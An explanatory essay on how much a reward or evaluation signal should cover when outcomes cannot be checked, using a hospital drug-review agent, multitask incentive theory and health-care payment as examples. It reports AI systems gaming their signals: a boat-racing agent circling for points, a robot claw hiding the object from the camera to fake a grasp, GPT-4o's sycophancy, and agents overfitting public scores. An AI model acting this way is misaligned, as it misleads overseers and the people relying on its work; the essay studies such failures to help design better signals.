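# Deciding what an AI reward or evaluation signal should cover when outcomes cannot be audited

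## What a reward signal covers and what it leaves out

A reward signal is a number that developers use in training to make some behaviours of an AI system more likely and others less. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn from large amounts of text, and developers apply reward signals afterwards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating may come from a fixed check, such as a comparison with a known answer, or from a judge, the person or model that decides whether a response meets a criterion or is good overall.

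Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, set out the arithmetic of one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt gets a reward r. The training program then computes

A = (r − m) / σ

where m is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Attempts with a positive A become more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. If one attempt in four scores 1 and the other three score 0, the average is 0.25, the successful attempt gets about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. Everything the developer cares about has to pass through r. Two attempts that differ in a way that leaves r unchanged get the same treatment, however much the difference matters to the people who will use the result. An omitted outcome is something the designer cares about that cannot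 change the signal.

An early demonstration came from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Researchers at OpenAI used the in-game score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way along the track and did not finish the course, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game score was a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the outcome that matters. Circling the lagoon was reward hacking, which means raising the score while moving away from what its designers meant it to represent. How far such a gap distorts behaviour depends partly on incentive strength, which is how much the signal,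 and training on it, pushes behaviour towards a higher score.

### Scores used to select

An evaluation signal is a score that people use to compare, select or approve systems, whether or not anyone trains on it. OpenAI had trouble with both its reward and evaluation signals in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of the checks before launch tracked sycophancy. The automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave positive results. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update on the strength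 of the positive results, and began to withdraw it within days.

Selecting on a score creates an incentive even without training. Anyone who generates many candidates and keeps the highest scorer will keep whatever produced the score, including features that do harm elsewhere. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) tested this with three language models that did not change during the experiment. The models proposed rewrites of short programs for graphics processors, and a loop kept a rewrite only if it beat the current best on a set of measured configurations. Another configuration served as a held-out signal, a measure of quality kept out of training (here, out of the search) and used only to check whether the score still tracks what matters.

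Of 53 programs that won on the measured configurations, 16 failed to carry the gain over to the held-out one. One of them ran at 2.10 times the original speed on the measured configurations but at 0.34 times on the held-out one. Nobody had prompted the models to game the score. According to Gallego's own audit, however, two of the 16 failed because the hardware left no room for a speedup. The models also saw their scores between rounds, so they were under pressure from that feedback as well as from selection.

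Pressure from a user can have a similar effect. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), two coding agents worked over several rounds to raise a public score. They reached 100 percent in every run, but their average accuracy on hidden data stayed near 81 percent.

Developers compete on public benchmarks, which puts whole models under the same kind of selection. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that are alike except that, when unsure, one admits it and the other guesses. If right answers earn a point and everything else earns nothing, the guesser ranks higher. Of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

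### The scope of a signal

A hospital's drug committee decides which medicines the hospital stocks and when doctors may prescribe them. Suppose the committee gets its evidence reviews from an AI agent, a language model that can search databases and use other tools over many steps. The committee wants to know whether a new blood thinner should replace the current one. The agent finds the trials, extracts their results, judges how far to trust them and writes a review. Hospital pharmacists check the draft, the committee votes, and patients take the chosen drug for years. The hospital cares about at least six outcomes: coverage of the relevant studies, the truth of the claims, sound weighing of the evidence, brevity, the reviewers' time, and the patients' later health.

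The scope of a signal is everything that can change it. It has five dimensions: the qualities of the result, the parts of the work, the costs, the period of time and the people affected. Designers tend to think of qualities first, and often write them down as a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge uses to mark a response. A rubric for the drug review might give points for coverage and accurate figures but none for weighing the evidence well. Which parts of the work to cover is a separate choice. A judge who reads only the finished review cannot reward the careful search behind it, or penalise the agent for finding a trial and leaving it out without saying so.

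The agent uses computing power, the hospital pays journal fees, and pharmacists spend hours on checking. In bundling, a designer counts several of these in one score, so that the agent has to weigh them against each other. In a carve-out, the designer deliberately leaves one out of the score and handles it separately or not at all.

GPT-4o became sycophantic partly because its feedback covered too short a period. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A score that the review agent receives on the day of the committee's vote also leaves out what happens later.

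OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default cannot capture every preference among the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. The drug committee has a harder version of this problem, because pharmacists can rate a review but patients will never see it. If nothing that happens to patients can change the score, the rubric leaves them out, even if every line mentions patient safety.

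### Rewarded, penalised or ignored

A signal can reward a behaviour, penalise it or ignore it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common scheme for training models on factual questions that does all three: it gives a positive reward for a correct answer, a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and zero for declining to answer. The size of the penalty sets how sure the model should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points, a model with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − λ(1 − q) from answering, which is above zero only when q is above λ/(1 + λ). Kalai and colleagues propose the same scheme for benchmarks and give the example of a 9-point penalty, which makes answering worthwhile only above 90 percent confidence. Without a penalty, guessing never scores worse than declining to answer.

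Training reduces a behaviour that the reward ignores when that behaviour competes with a rewarded one for the same effort. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small language models on mathematics problems that had answers. A correct answer scored 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both scored 0, so the reward did not penalise refusal more than a wrong answer. After training, the models had almost stopped refusing, with refusal rates of 0 to 2 percent on test problems that the researchers had altered to make them unanswerable.

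The group formula shows why. When one attempt in four finds the answer, a refusal's score of 0 is below the average of 0.25, so the formula gives it −0.58, the same as a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues used a related training method, which also discourages refusals because a refusal gives up the chance of a point. They then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only a refusal scored. Refusal rates on the test set rose to between 73 and 90 percent in three of the four models but stayed at 1 percent in the smallest. The change also reduced accuracy on solvable problems, usually by five percentage points or fewer.

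Ma and colleagues found a similar effect on confidence when they trained an eight-billion-parameter model with a reward only for correct answers. The model's average confidence on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but its accuracy did not rise enough to justify the increase. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, grew from 0.312 to 0.362. The reward had no term for whether the model's confidence was well founded.

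Outcomes that a reward signal omits do not always get worse. In Gallego's experiment, 37 of the 53 winning programs carried their gains over to the held-out configuration, often because a better algorithm helps everywhere, though four of them benefited from task descriptions that revealed the configuration. Similarly, a review agent that searches more carefully will probably get more facts right. Problems arise when the omitted outcome needs separate effort, such as reading a trial's appendix to find out why patients dropped out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue formally that an optimised agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation omits.

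### Outcomes that nobody can check in time

An outcome is unauditable if the evaluator cannot establish its true value in time, with reasonable resources, or at all. Evaluators can also leave out outcomes they could audit. For example, the hospital can count the words in a review but still leave length out of the score. An unauditable outcome can be scored indirectly through a proxy. For patients' health, the hospital could use whether the review reports known side effects.

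The most obvious obstacle is delay. A bleeding risk that builds up over five years cannot affect a score that the developer needs this week. Other outcomes are counterfactual, meaning their value depends on a comparison with something that did not happen. If fewer patients have strokes after the committee adopts the new drug, the hospital still does not know how many would have had them on the old one.

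The evaluator may also lack the necessary expertise. Shi and colleagues needed to check whether their altered problems really were unanswerable. Crowd workers couldn't do this because many of the problems came from olympiad-level competitions, so two of the authors reviewed 300 samples themselves. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.519 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other checks are possible but take too much work. If a pharmacist had to repeat the agent's whole literature search by hand to see what it missed, the hospital would have little reason to use the agent.

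An agent can conceal an outcome when it can influence what the evaluator sees. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people compared video clips of a robot claw and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved that particular problem by adding visual depth cues. Concealment is a problem for designers because the evaluator's records show success, so they have no obvious reason to look again.

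The six outcomes of the drug review differ a good deal in how far the hospital can check them.

| Outcome | What a proper check would take | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the studies | An independent search of the literature | Cost |
| Truth of the claims | Comparing each claim with the study it cites | Cost; concealment, where a citation looks right but does not support the claim |
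| Weighing of the evidence | A second opinion from a specialist in trial methods | Expertise |
| Brevity | A word count | None |
| Reviewers' time | A log of hours | Slight, though a short log may only mean a careless check |
| Patients' later health | Years of follow-up, and a comparison with patients on the other drug | Delay; counterfactual |

Brevity is the easiest of these to check, and the hospital would probably give it up first. The committee exists for the sake of patients' health, which is the hardest to check.

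### Incomplete contracts and incomplete rewards

Economists and lawyers have long studied contracts that cannot cover every situation. A complete contingent contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that such contracts are routinely impossible to write, and that AI rewards are incomplete for largely similar reasons.

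Contract drafters and reward designers both fail to foresee some circumstances. Both also stop adding terms at some point, because working out each one takes effort and money. Other matters are non-contractible because the parties cannot observe them, or can observe them but could not prove them to a court at reasonable cost. Unauditable outcomes resemble these matters, although Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare non-contractible terms to rewards that no known learning technique can implement.

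Incompleteness can also be deliberate. Parties to a contract may leave a term open because they expect to renegotiate once they know more, or because they expect a court with better information to fill it in. A developer who releases a system with a provisional reward and plans to revise it makes a similar choice, and accepts the risk of what the system does in the meantime. The parallel is weaker when one party keeps quiet about a contingency to protect private information, because designers do not bargain with a machine over its reward.

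The most serious difference between a reward signal and a contract is what happens when something is left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot whose reward depends only on carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot will knock it over. A human mover on the same terms will walk around the vase, even though the contract does not mention vases, because norms, courts and reputation supply implied terms that neither party has to write down. If the mover broke the vase, a court might award damages, the employer might dismiss the mover, others might hear of it and refuse to hire them, and the mover might feel ashamed.

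A longer list of rules would not give the robot the same thing. If the boxes held medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, nobody would mind a broken vase, unless it was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need machines that can interpret a community's norms and give negative weight to actions that break them. A pharmacist who writes reviews for the drug committee already works under such norms. Even if the hospital paid by the page, leaving out a trial with unexpected deaths would put the pharmacist's licence and reputation at risk.

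Language models have changed this somewhat since 2018, because they learn from human writing and follow many conventions that nobody has scored. It is unclear how reliably they follow those conventions when breaking them would raise their score, and Gallego's experiment gives some reason for doubt. The task descriptions given to the models explicitly required programs that would work for any configuration, but the loop measured only some configurations, and several of the winning programs were slow or wrong on the rest.

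## Why leaving something out changes behaviour

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses. Their explanation is that most jobs combine several tasks. A bonus for one task motivates the worker, but it also draws attention away from the others, including any that are not measured.

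One example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach the basic skills that standardised tests cover. Teachers can also raise scores without teaching anything. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students in her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

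### A bonus for one task out of two

Suppose the hospital pays a pharmacist to write its drug reviews. The pharmacist puts effort t1 into searching for trials and effort t2 into weighing the evidence. The hospital can count the trials, with some error, but it cannot measure how well the pharmacist weighs them. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus a1 for each unit of measured search. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of such a case uses these quantities:

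- B is the benefit to the hospital. B1 and B2 are the extra benefits from a little more search and a little more weighing.
- C is the pharmacist's private cost of effort. C1 and C2 are the extra costs of a little more search and a little more weighing.
- C11 and C22 measure how quickly the extra cost of each task rises as the pharmacist does more of it. C12 measures how much additional search raises the extra cost of weighing.
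- r is the pharmacist's dislike of risk, and s² is the variance of the error in the count.

The pharmacist searches until the extra cost equals the bonus (C1 = a1). Weighing earns no bonus, so the pharmacist stops weighing when more of it would become a burden (C2 = 0). If a higher bonus increases search by one unit, weighing must change by −C12/C22 units to keep C2 at zero.

The hospital looks for the bonus that gives the largest joint surplus, B − C − ½·r·s²·a1². The last term is the compensation that the pharmacist needs for an uncertain income. The fixed wage drops out because it only moves money from the hospital to the pharmacist. At the best bonus a small change in a1 leaves the surplus the same, which gives

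a1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22)]

The numerator is the value of a unit of search minus the value of the weighing it displaces. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the count is noisy and the pharmacist dislikes risk. An AI system has no income at stake, so for a reward signal the risk aversion r is zero and the denominator is 1. The problem remains because the numerator still includes the displaced weighing. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their argument does not depend on risk aversion.

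Two tasks are substitutes if C12 is positive, meaning that an hour on one makes the next hour on the other harder, as it does for a pharmacist with a deadline. They are complements if C12 is negative, for example if reading many trials makes it easier to judge each one. The best bonus for search is lower than the value of the search itself if the tasks are substitutes, and higher if they are complements and there is no risk. The hospital cannot pay for weighing directly, so if the tasks are substitutes, it can use pay to encourage weighing only by offering less for search. If they are complements, a higher bonus for search also encourages weighing.

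For example, let the cost of effort be ½t1² + ½t2² + ½t1t2 − t1 − t2, let the benefit be t1 + t2, and ignore risk. The two negative terms mean that the pharmacist likes doing some of each task even without a bonus. Single-task models usually assume that people do nothing unless paid, which makes no difference in those models but matters with several tasks, because a bonus for one task can displace unpaid effort on another. The conditions C1 = a1 and C2 = 0 give t1 = (2 + 4a1)/3 and t2 = (2 − 2a1)/3.

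| Bonus for search | Search | Weighing | Surplus, both tasks equally valuable | Surplus, weighing worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When the tasks are equally valuable, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what a unit of search is worth, because each unit of search displaces half a unit of weighing. A bonus of 1 pays the pharmacist the full value of the search, but leaves the hospital and the pharmacist together no better off than no bonus at all. If the hospital could measure both tasks and paid 1 for each, the pharmacist's effort would be 1.33 on each task and their combined surplus would be 2.67. Being unable to measure weighing therefore lowers the surplus by 0.5, even when the hospital sets the best possible bonus.

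If weighing is worth three times as much as search, every positive bonus does harm. The formula gives a bonus of −0.5, which would mean fining the pharmacist for finding trials. A fine would not work if the pharmacist could freely leave trials off the list. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this possibility to show that an employer may do best to offer no incentive for a useful task, even one it can measure perfectly.

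### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a home renovation. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. The burden of the work on the contractor depends only on the total hours, not on how they are divided, and the contractor is content to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus.

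Any bonus for finishing on time pays the contractor for hours spent on speed but not for hours spent on detail. Both take the same effort, so the contractor spends every hour on speed, and the job is worthless. With a penalty for speed, the contractor spends no time on it and also works fewer hours in total. With a fixed wage, the contractor does not mind how the hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's instructions. The fixed wage is therefore best, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

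The same reasoning fits some patterns in business. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchise owners kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. These observations agree with the theory but do not test it against every alternative explanation. For example, homeowners and contractors often change their plans, which alone could make a deadline clause useless.

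A reward signal has no exact counterpart to a fixed wage. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, r − m is zero for all of them and training doesn't change the behaviour. The closest a developer can come is to keep a task out of the reward, give the system instructions about it, and rely on what the system already does. Instructions work for the contractor because no bonus creates a reason to neglect them. But a review agent that earns points for every trial it finds has an incentive to neglect an instruction to weigh the evidence carefully.

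### Optimising a partial score without limit

The pharmacist in the example stops working when more effort is no longer worthwhile. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models an optimiser that keeps going. In the model, the world has L attributes that people care about, and utility U rises with each of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the optimiser a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes, and the optimiser keeps raising the proxy as far as the constraint permits.

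Theorem 1 shows that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could score higher by slightly reducing one of those attributes and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so it would not yet have settled.

Driving an omitted attribute to its floor need not be a bad result, since people might not mind much. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is bad. For any utility level u, however low, optimising a proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring utility down to u or below if that attribute's floor is low enough, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds exactly when, for every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact.

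A compact set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. In this model, that means pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. The condition fails if people would accept endless losses in one attribute in return for gains in another. For example, if utility is the sum of two attributes and that sum cannot exceed 10, an optimiser can trade one attribute for the other forever while utility stays at 10. The condition holds in the more common case where each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the one before or requires giving up more of the other attributes.

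Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designer uses revenue and engagement quality as the proxy. As the system optimises this proxy, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair.

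Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system treats the two attributes in each pair equally.

| Stage | Revenue, engagement quality | Diversity, well-being | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for people | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 7, 7 | 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
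| End | 7.07, 7.07 | 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The last step raises the proxy by only 1 percent but lowers utility by almost 2 points. A developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout and could not tell when utility began to fall. The loss here is limited because the attributes cannot fall below zero. In a hospital, some omitted outcomes, such as deaths from bleeding, can get much worse than that.

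### Why a shorter reward is rarely a safe one

Theorem 2 depends on particular assumptions about utility and resources. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked more generally whether any proxy can be safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with a higher expected proxy value never lowers the expected value of the true reward, and hackable otherwise.

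Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic outscores one that cleans both of the other rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. They suggest that details can be left out as long as together they matter less than any single detail that stays in.

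This rule assumes that the robot always does the same thing. One robot might clean the attic with a probability of 10 percent and otherwise clean nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. On the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, their expected scores are 0.1 and 0, but to the owner they are worth 0.1 and 1. The first robot scores higher on the proxy but is worth less to the owner, so the proxy that seemed safe is hackable once the robot can act at random.

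Skalse and colleagues prove that this is true in general. If a system can use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so it is always possible to combine a small gain on what the proxy covers with a larger loss on what it omits. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. Language models normally sample their words from a probability distribution, so the result for random policies is the relevant one for them.

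When a system has to choose from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but constructing it requires knowing the true reward.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if the two rewards rank even one pair of policies differently, including policies that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing reward gives no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve it. Hackable proxies also do not always cause trouble in practice. The paper cites experiments by Pan and others in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem shows that nearly every shortened reward cannot be guaranteed safe, but it does not predict how often or how badly such rewards fail.

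### Predicting which qualities lose

A designer who has to leave something out would like to know in advance what will suffer. Wang and Huang's preprint of March 2026 offers an index for this purpose. It applies the two-task theory to an AI system with a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, and any number of qualities. Each quality improves with effort, but by less and less. The distortion index of a quality is

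D = λ·(v/w) + (1 − λ)

where w is the quality's true importance, v is the weight that the signal gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the signal drives the system's behaviour. The remaining share, 1 − λ, is how far the system already acts on the designer's real priorities. For an omitted quality v is zero, so its index is 1 − λ, lower than that of any quality in the signal. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

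They use the index to explain sycophancy. Human raters struggle to tell correct but uncomfortable answers from incorrect but pleasing ones. A signal based on their ratings therefore gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, so satisfaction has the higher index.

In Corollary 1(b), they go further and claim that a quality in the signal gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. This does not follow from their model. Let g(e) be the quality that an effort e produces, and g′(e) the extra quality from a little more effort. The system divides its budget so that D·w·g′(e) has the same value, μ, for every quality. In the ideal division, w·g′(e) has the same value, μ₀, for every quality. These values, called budget multipliers, measure what a little more budget would be worth. Dividing the first condition by the second shows that a quality gets more than its ideal effort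 only if its index exceeds μ/μ₀. That ratio depends on all the indices and is usually not 1.

Suppose accuracy, coverage and weighing matter equally for the drug review, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, each gets a third of the effort. Now suppose λ is 0.5 and the signal gives accuracy 1.4 times its true weight, gives coverage 5 times its true weight and omits weighing. The indices are then 1.2 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 0.5 for weighing. With square roots, effort is proportional to the square of the index, so the proportions are 1.44, 9 and 0.25, and accuracy gets about 13 percent of the effort, coverage 84 percent and weighing 2 percent. By the corollary, accuracy should get too much effort, but its share falls from 33 to 13 percent because its index is well below the ratio μ/μ₀, which is about 1.89.

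The opposite error is also possible. If accuracy has an index of 0.9 and the signal omits both coverage and weighing, with indices of 0.5, accuracy gets 62 percent of the effort even though its weight in the signal is below its true weight. Wang and Huang's main result, that omitted qualities get too little effort, still holds after the correction because their index is always the lowest. But a designer cannot judge a criterion by its own weight alone, because heavily rewarding coverage takes effort from every other quality, including others that the signal rewards.

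Wang and Huang also argue that coverage shrinks as an agent gets more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that work together adds another, such as whether the agent passes the right database results to its statistics program. If all pairs interact, 5 tools produce 15 qualities and 20 tools produce 210. An evaluation team that can check two qualities per tool covers 67 percent of them with 5 tools but only 19 percent with 20. The covered share tends towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

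The counting is correct if its premises hold, but a smaller covered share need not mean worse results. Many of the new qualities may matter very little, or may improve along with qualities that the signal covers. Wang and Huang claim that the distortion grows without bound as coverage falls, but the earlier proposition they rely on does not establish this. They propose testing the claim by giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the unscored qualities, but they leave this to future work.

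They also argue that one overall judgement of the agent's work would not avoid the problem, because a single number covers only one dimension of quality. Their own model counts against this, since the system in it maximises a single weighted sum of many qualities. An overall score that responded to every quality would cover them all by the definition of the index, and the difficulty would then be in choosing its weights.

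### Covering everything with the wrong weights

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies with missing attributes. A proxy can also include every attribute but set the wrong trade-offs between them. The paper's model assumes that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded and that the proxy, like human value, increases with each attribute.

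Optimising a proxy that covers every attribute leads to an efficient combination, one where nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. Cross and colleagues prove that it guarantees nothing more, because any efficient combination, however little people value it, can result from optimising some proxy of this kind. In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant using a proxy that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. If the proxy sets the wrong exchange rate between them, the agent spends its budget on the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

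The content recommender shows how ordinary such an error can be. If its proxy includes all four attributes but weights revenue and engagement quality at 10 and diversity and well-being at 1, the optimum is about 7.04 for each of the heavily weighted attributes and 0.70 for each of the others. Utility is then about 15.5, which is better than the 14.14 from leaving out diversity and well-being but still worse than the 16 at the start.

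The theorem shows that bad proxies of this kind exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that estimating this likelihood would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce. For the drug committee, the theorem means that adding a line on patient safety to the rubric does little until someone decides how many points it is worth.

Rewarding the wrong thing can do as much damage as leaving out the right one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that can reach a valuable final goal through an intermediate step. The proxy reward is correct except that it also rewards the intermediate step, at a twentieth of the reward for the goal. After reaching the goal, the system has to spend a very long time in a state that earns little, so its average reward is higher if it stays at the intermediate step and never goes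 on. A review agent that earned a few points for every database query could similarly keep searching when it should be writing.

Sometimes a designer cannot get the desired behaviour by reweighting the existing criteria. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) models a designer who can reward only coarse features of a model's output, and notes that no reward on those features will produce certain outputs. Suppose the judge of a drug review scores only coverage and readability, and an hour on trial appendices adds less to both than an hour on searching and editing. The agent then scores more by skipping the appendices, whatever weights the designer chooses. The designer needs another criterion, or several agents with different rewards whose results can be combined.

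### When an omission does little harm

An outcome is safest to omit when work on the outcomes in the signal makes it easier to achieve. In the pharmacist's example, changing the sign of the term ½t1t2 in the cost means that search makes weighing easier. Without a bonus, the pharmacist puts 2 units of effort into each task. The best bonus for search is now 1.5, which is more than a unit of search is worth. It raises search to 4 and weighing to 3, so the hospital gets better weighing without measuring it. Similarly, the better algorithms in Gallego's experiment also helped on the unscored configuration. Wang and Huang accept that effort on one quality can benefit a related quality that was omitted, but they expect some neglect to remain unless the two always move together.

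An omission also does less harm when the system has resources to spare. The optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model reduces diversity to free resources for something else. If the review agent has found every trial and can earn no more points for coverage, it has no reason to take time from weighing. This holds only if the score has a ceiling. If more effort always earns more points, as in Wang and Huang's model, the system will use any spare capacity on what the signal covers. Even with a ceiling, the signal gives the agent no reason to spend its remaining time on weighing.

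Even when resources are plentiful, an optimiser can damage omitted attributes in ways unrelated to competition for effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an optimiser that may ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain on the proxy, and find that in the worst case the best response is to switch it off immediately. Their more hopeful results assume that the optimiser wastes no resources, so everything it takes from an omitted attribute goes to the proxy. If it can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to arrange without a full list of them.

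Weak optimisation helps too. In the recommender example, utility rose from 16 to 20 before it fell. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an optimiser that wastes nothing is certain to make early gains of this kind if the proxy contains the attributes people currently value most relative to the resources they require. The guarantee holds only near the starting point, although a designer who keeps updating the proxy can extend it. To know when to stop, someone must observe the omitted attributes or have a good idea of how they are changing, which an unauditable outcome prevents. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting optimisation by design, for instance with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few percent of actions instead of always taking the highest scorer.

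Finally, a signal can safely omit an aim that the system already pursues. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if the worker's interests coincide with the employer's, the best bonus is zero and nothing goes wrong. In Wang and Huang's index, this is the case where λ is zero and every quality has an index of 1. Language models have many useful habits from earlier training, so a developer may reasonably decide not to score politeness or grammar in a drug review.

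In the economic model, however, a bonus changes what the pharmacist does but not what the pharmacist prefers. Training changes the system itself, so it can weaken the habits a developer relies on when leaving something out of the reward. In Shi and colleagues' models, training nearly eliminated the habit of declining unanswerable problems. A developer would have needed to test for that habit again after training, because the score for correct answers did not measure it.

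## Bundled payments and carve-outs in health care

Every health insurer has to decide which costs a doctor or hospital should bear. Researchers have often been able to observe what happened when an insurer changed those costs, which makes health care the richest source of evidence on scope. Health care also shares the central difficulty of reward design, because patients' health is only partly auditable. An insurer can use its billing records to count deaths, transfusions and readmissions, but not to measure how tired a patient feels.

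Much of the evidence comes from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people, including those with kidney failure. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the program.

### What each way of paying rewards

Under fee-for-service payment, the insurer pays a separate price for each test, drug or visit. Providers (doctors, hospitals and clinics) profit from every service that costs them less than its price, so they have a reason to supply more of those services.

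Under payment per episode, the insurer pays one amount for a course of treatment, such as a hip replacement and the recovery from it. Each service inside the episode reduces the provider's profit, but services outside it do not, even when the provider's decisions make them necessary.

Under capitation, the insurer pays a provider a fixed amount per person for all the care that person needs over a period, usually a month or a year. This leaves the provider few costs to shift onto others. But the provider earns most from people who need little care, so it has a reason to attract cheap patients and avoid expensive ones. Insurers respond with risk adjustment, paying more for patients whose records predict higher costs. Suppose two patients with identical records each bring in $10,000, but one will cost $8,000 and the other $12,000. A provider that can tell them apart still gains by attracting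 the first.

The position of the boundary can matter as much as the choice among these methods. Suppose a dialysis clinic can give a patient an extra dose of an anaemia drug at a cost of $100. Without enough of the drug, some patients need a blood transfusion in hospital, which costs $1,500. In one group of patients, the extra dose prevents one transfusion for every ten doses given, which saves an average of $150 per dose. In another group, it prevents one for every thirty, which saves $50. The table gives the clinic's profit or loss from the dose.

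| How the insurer pays the clinic | Dose that saves $150 | Dose that saves $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Per service, at $106 a dose | +$6 | +$6 |
| One payment that covers the drug but not transfusions | −$100 | −$100 |
| One payment that covers both | +$50 | −$50 |

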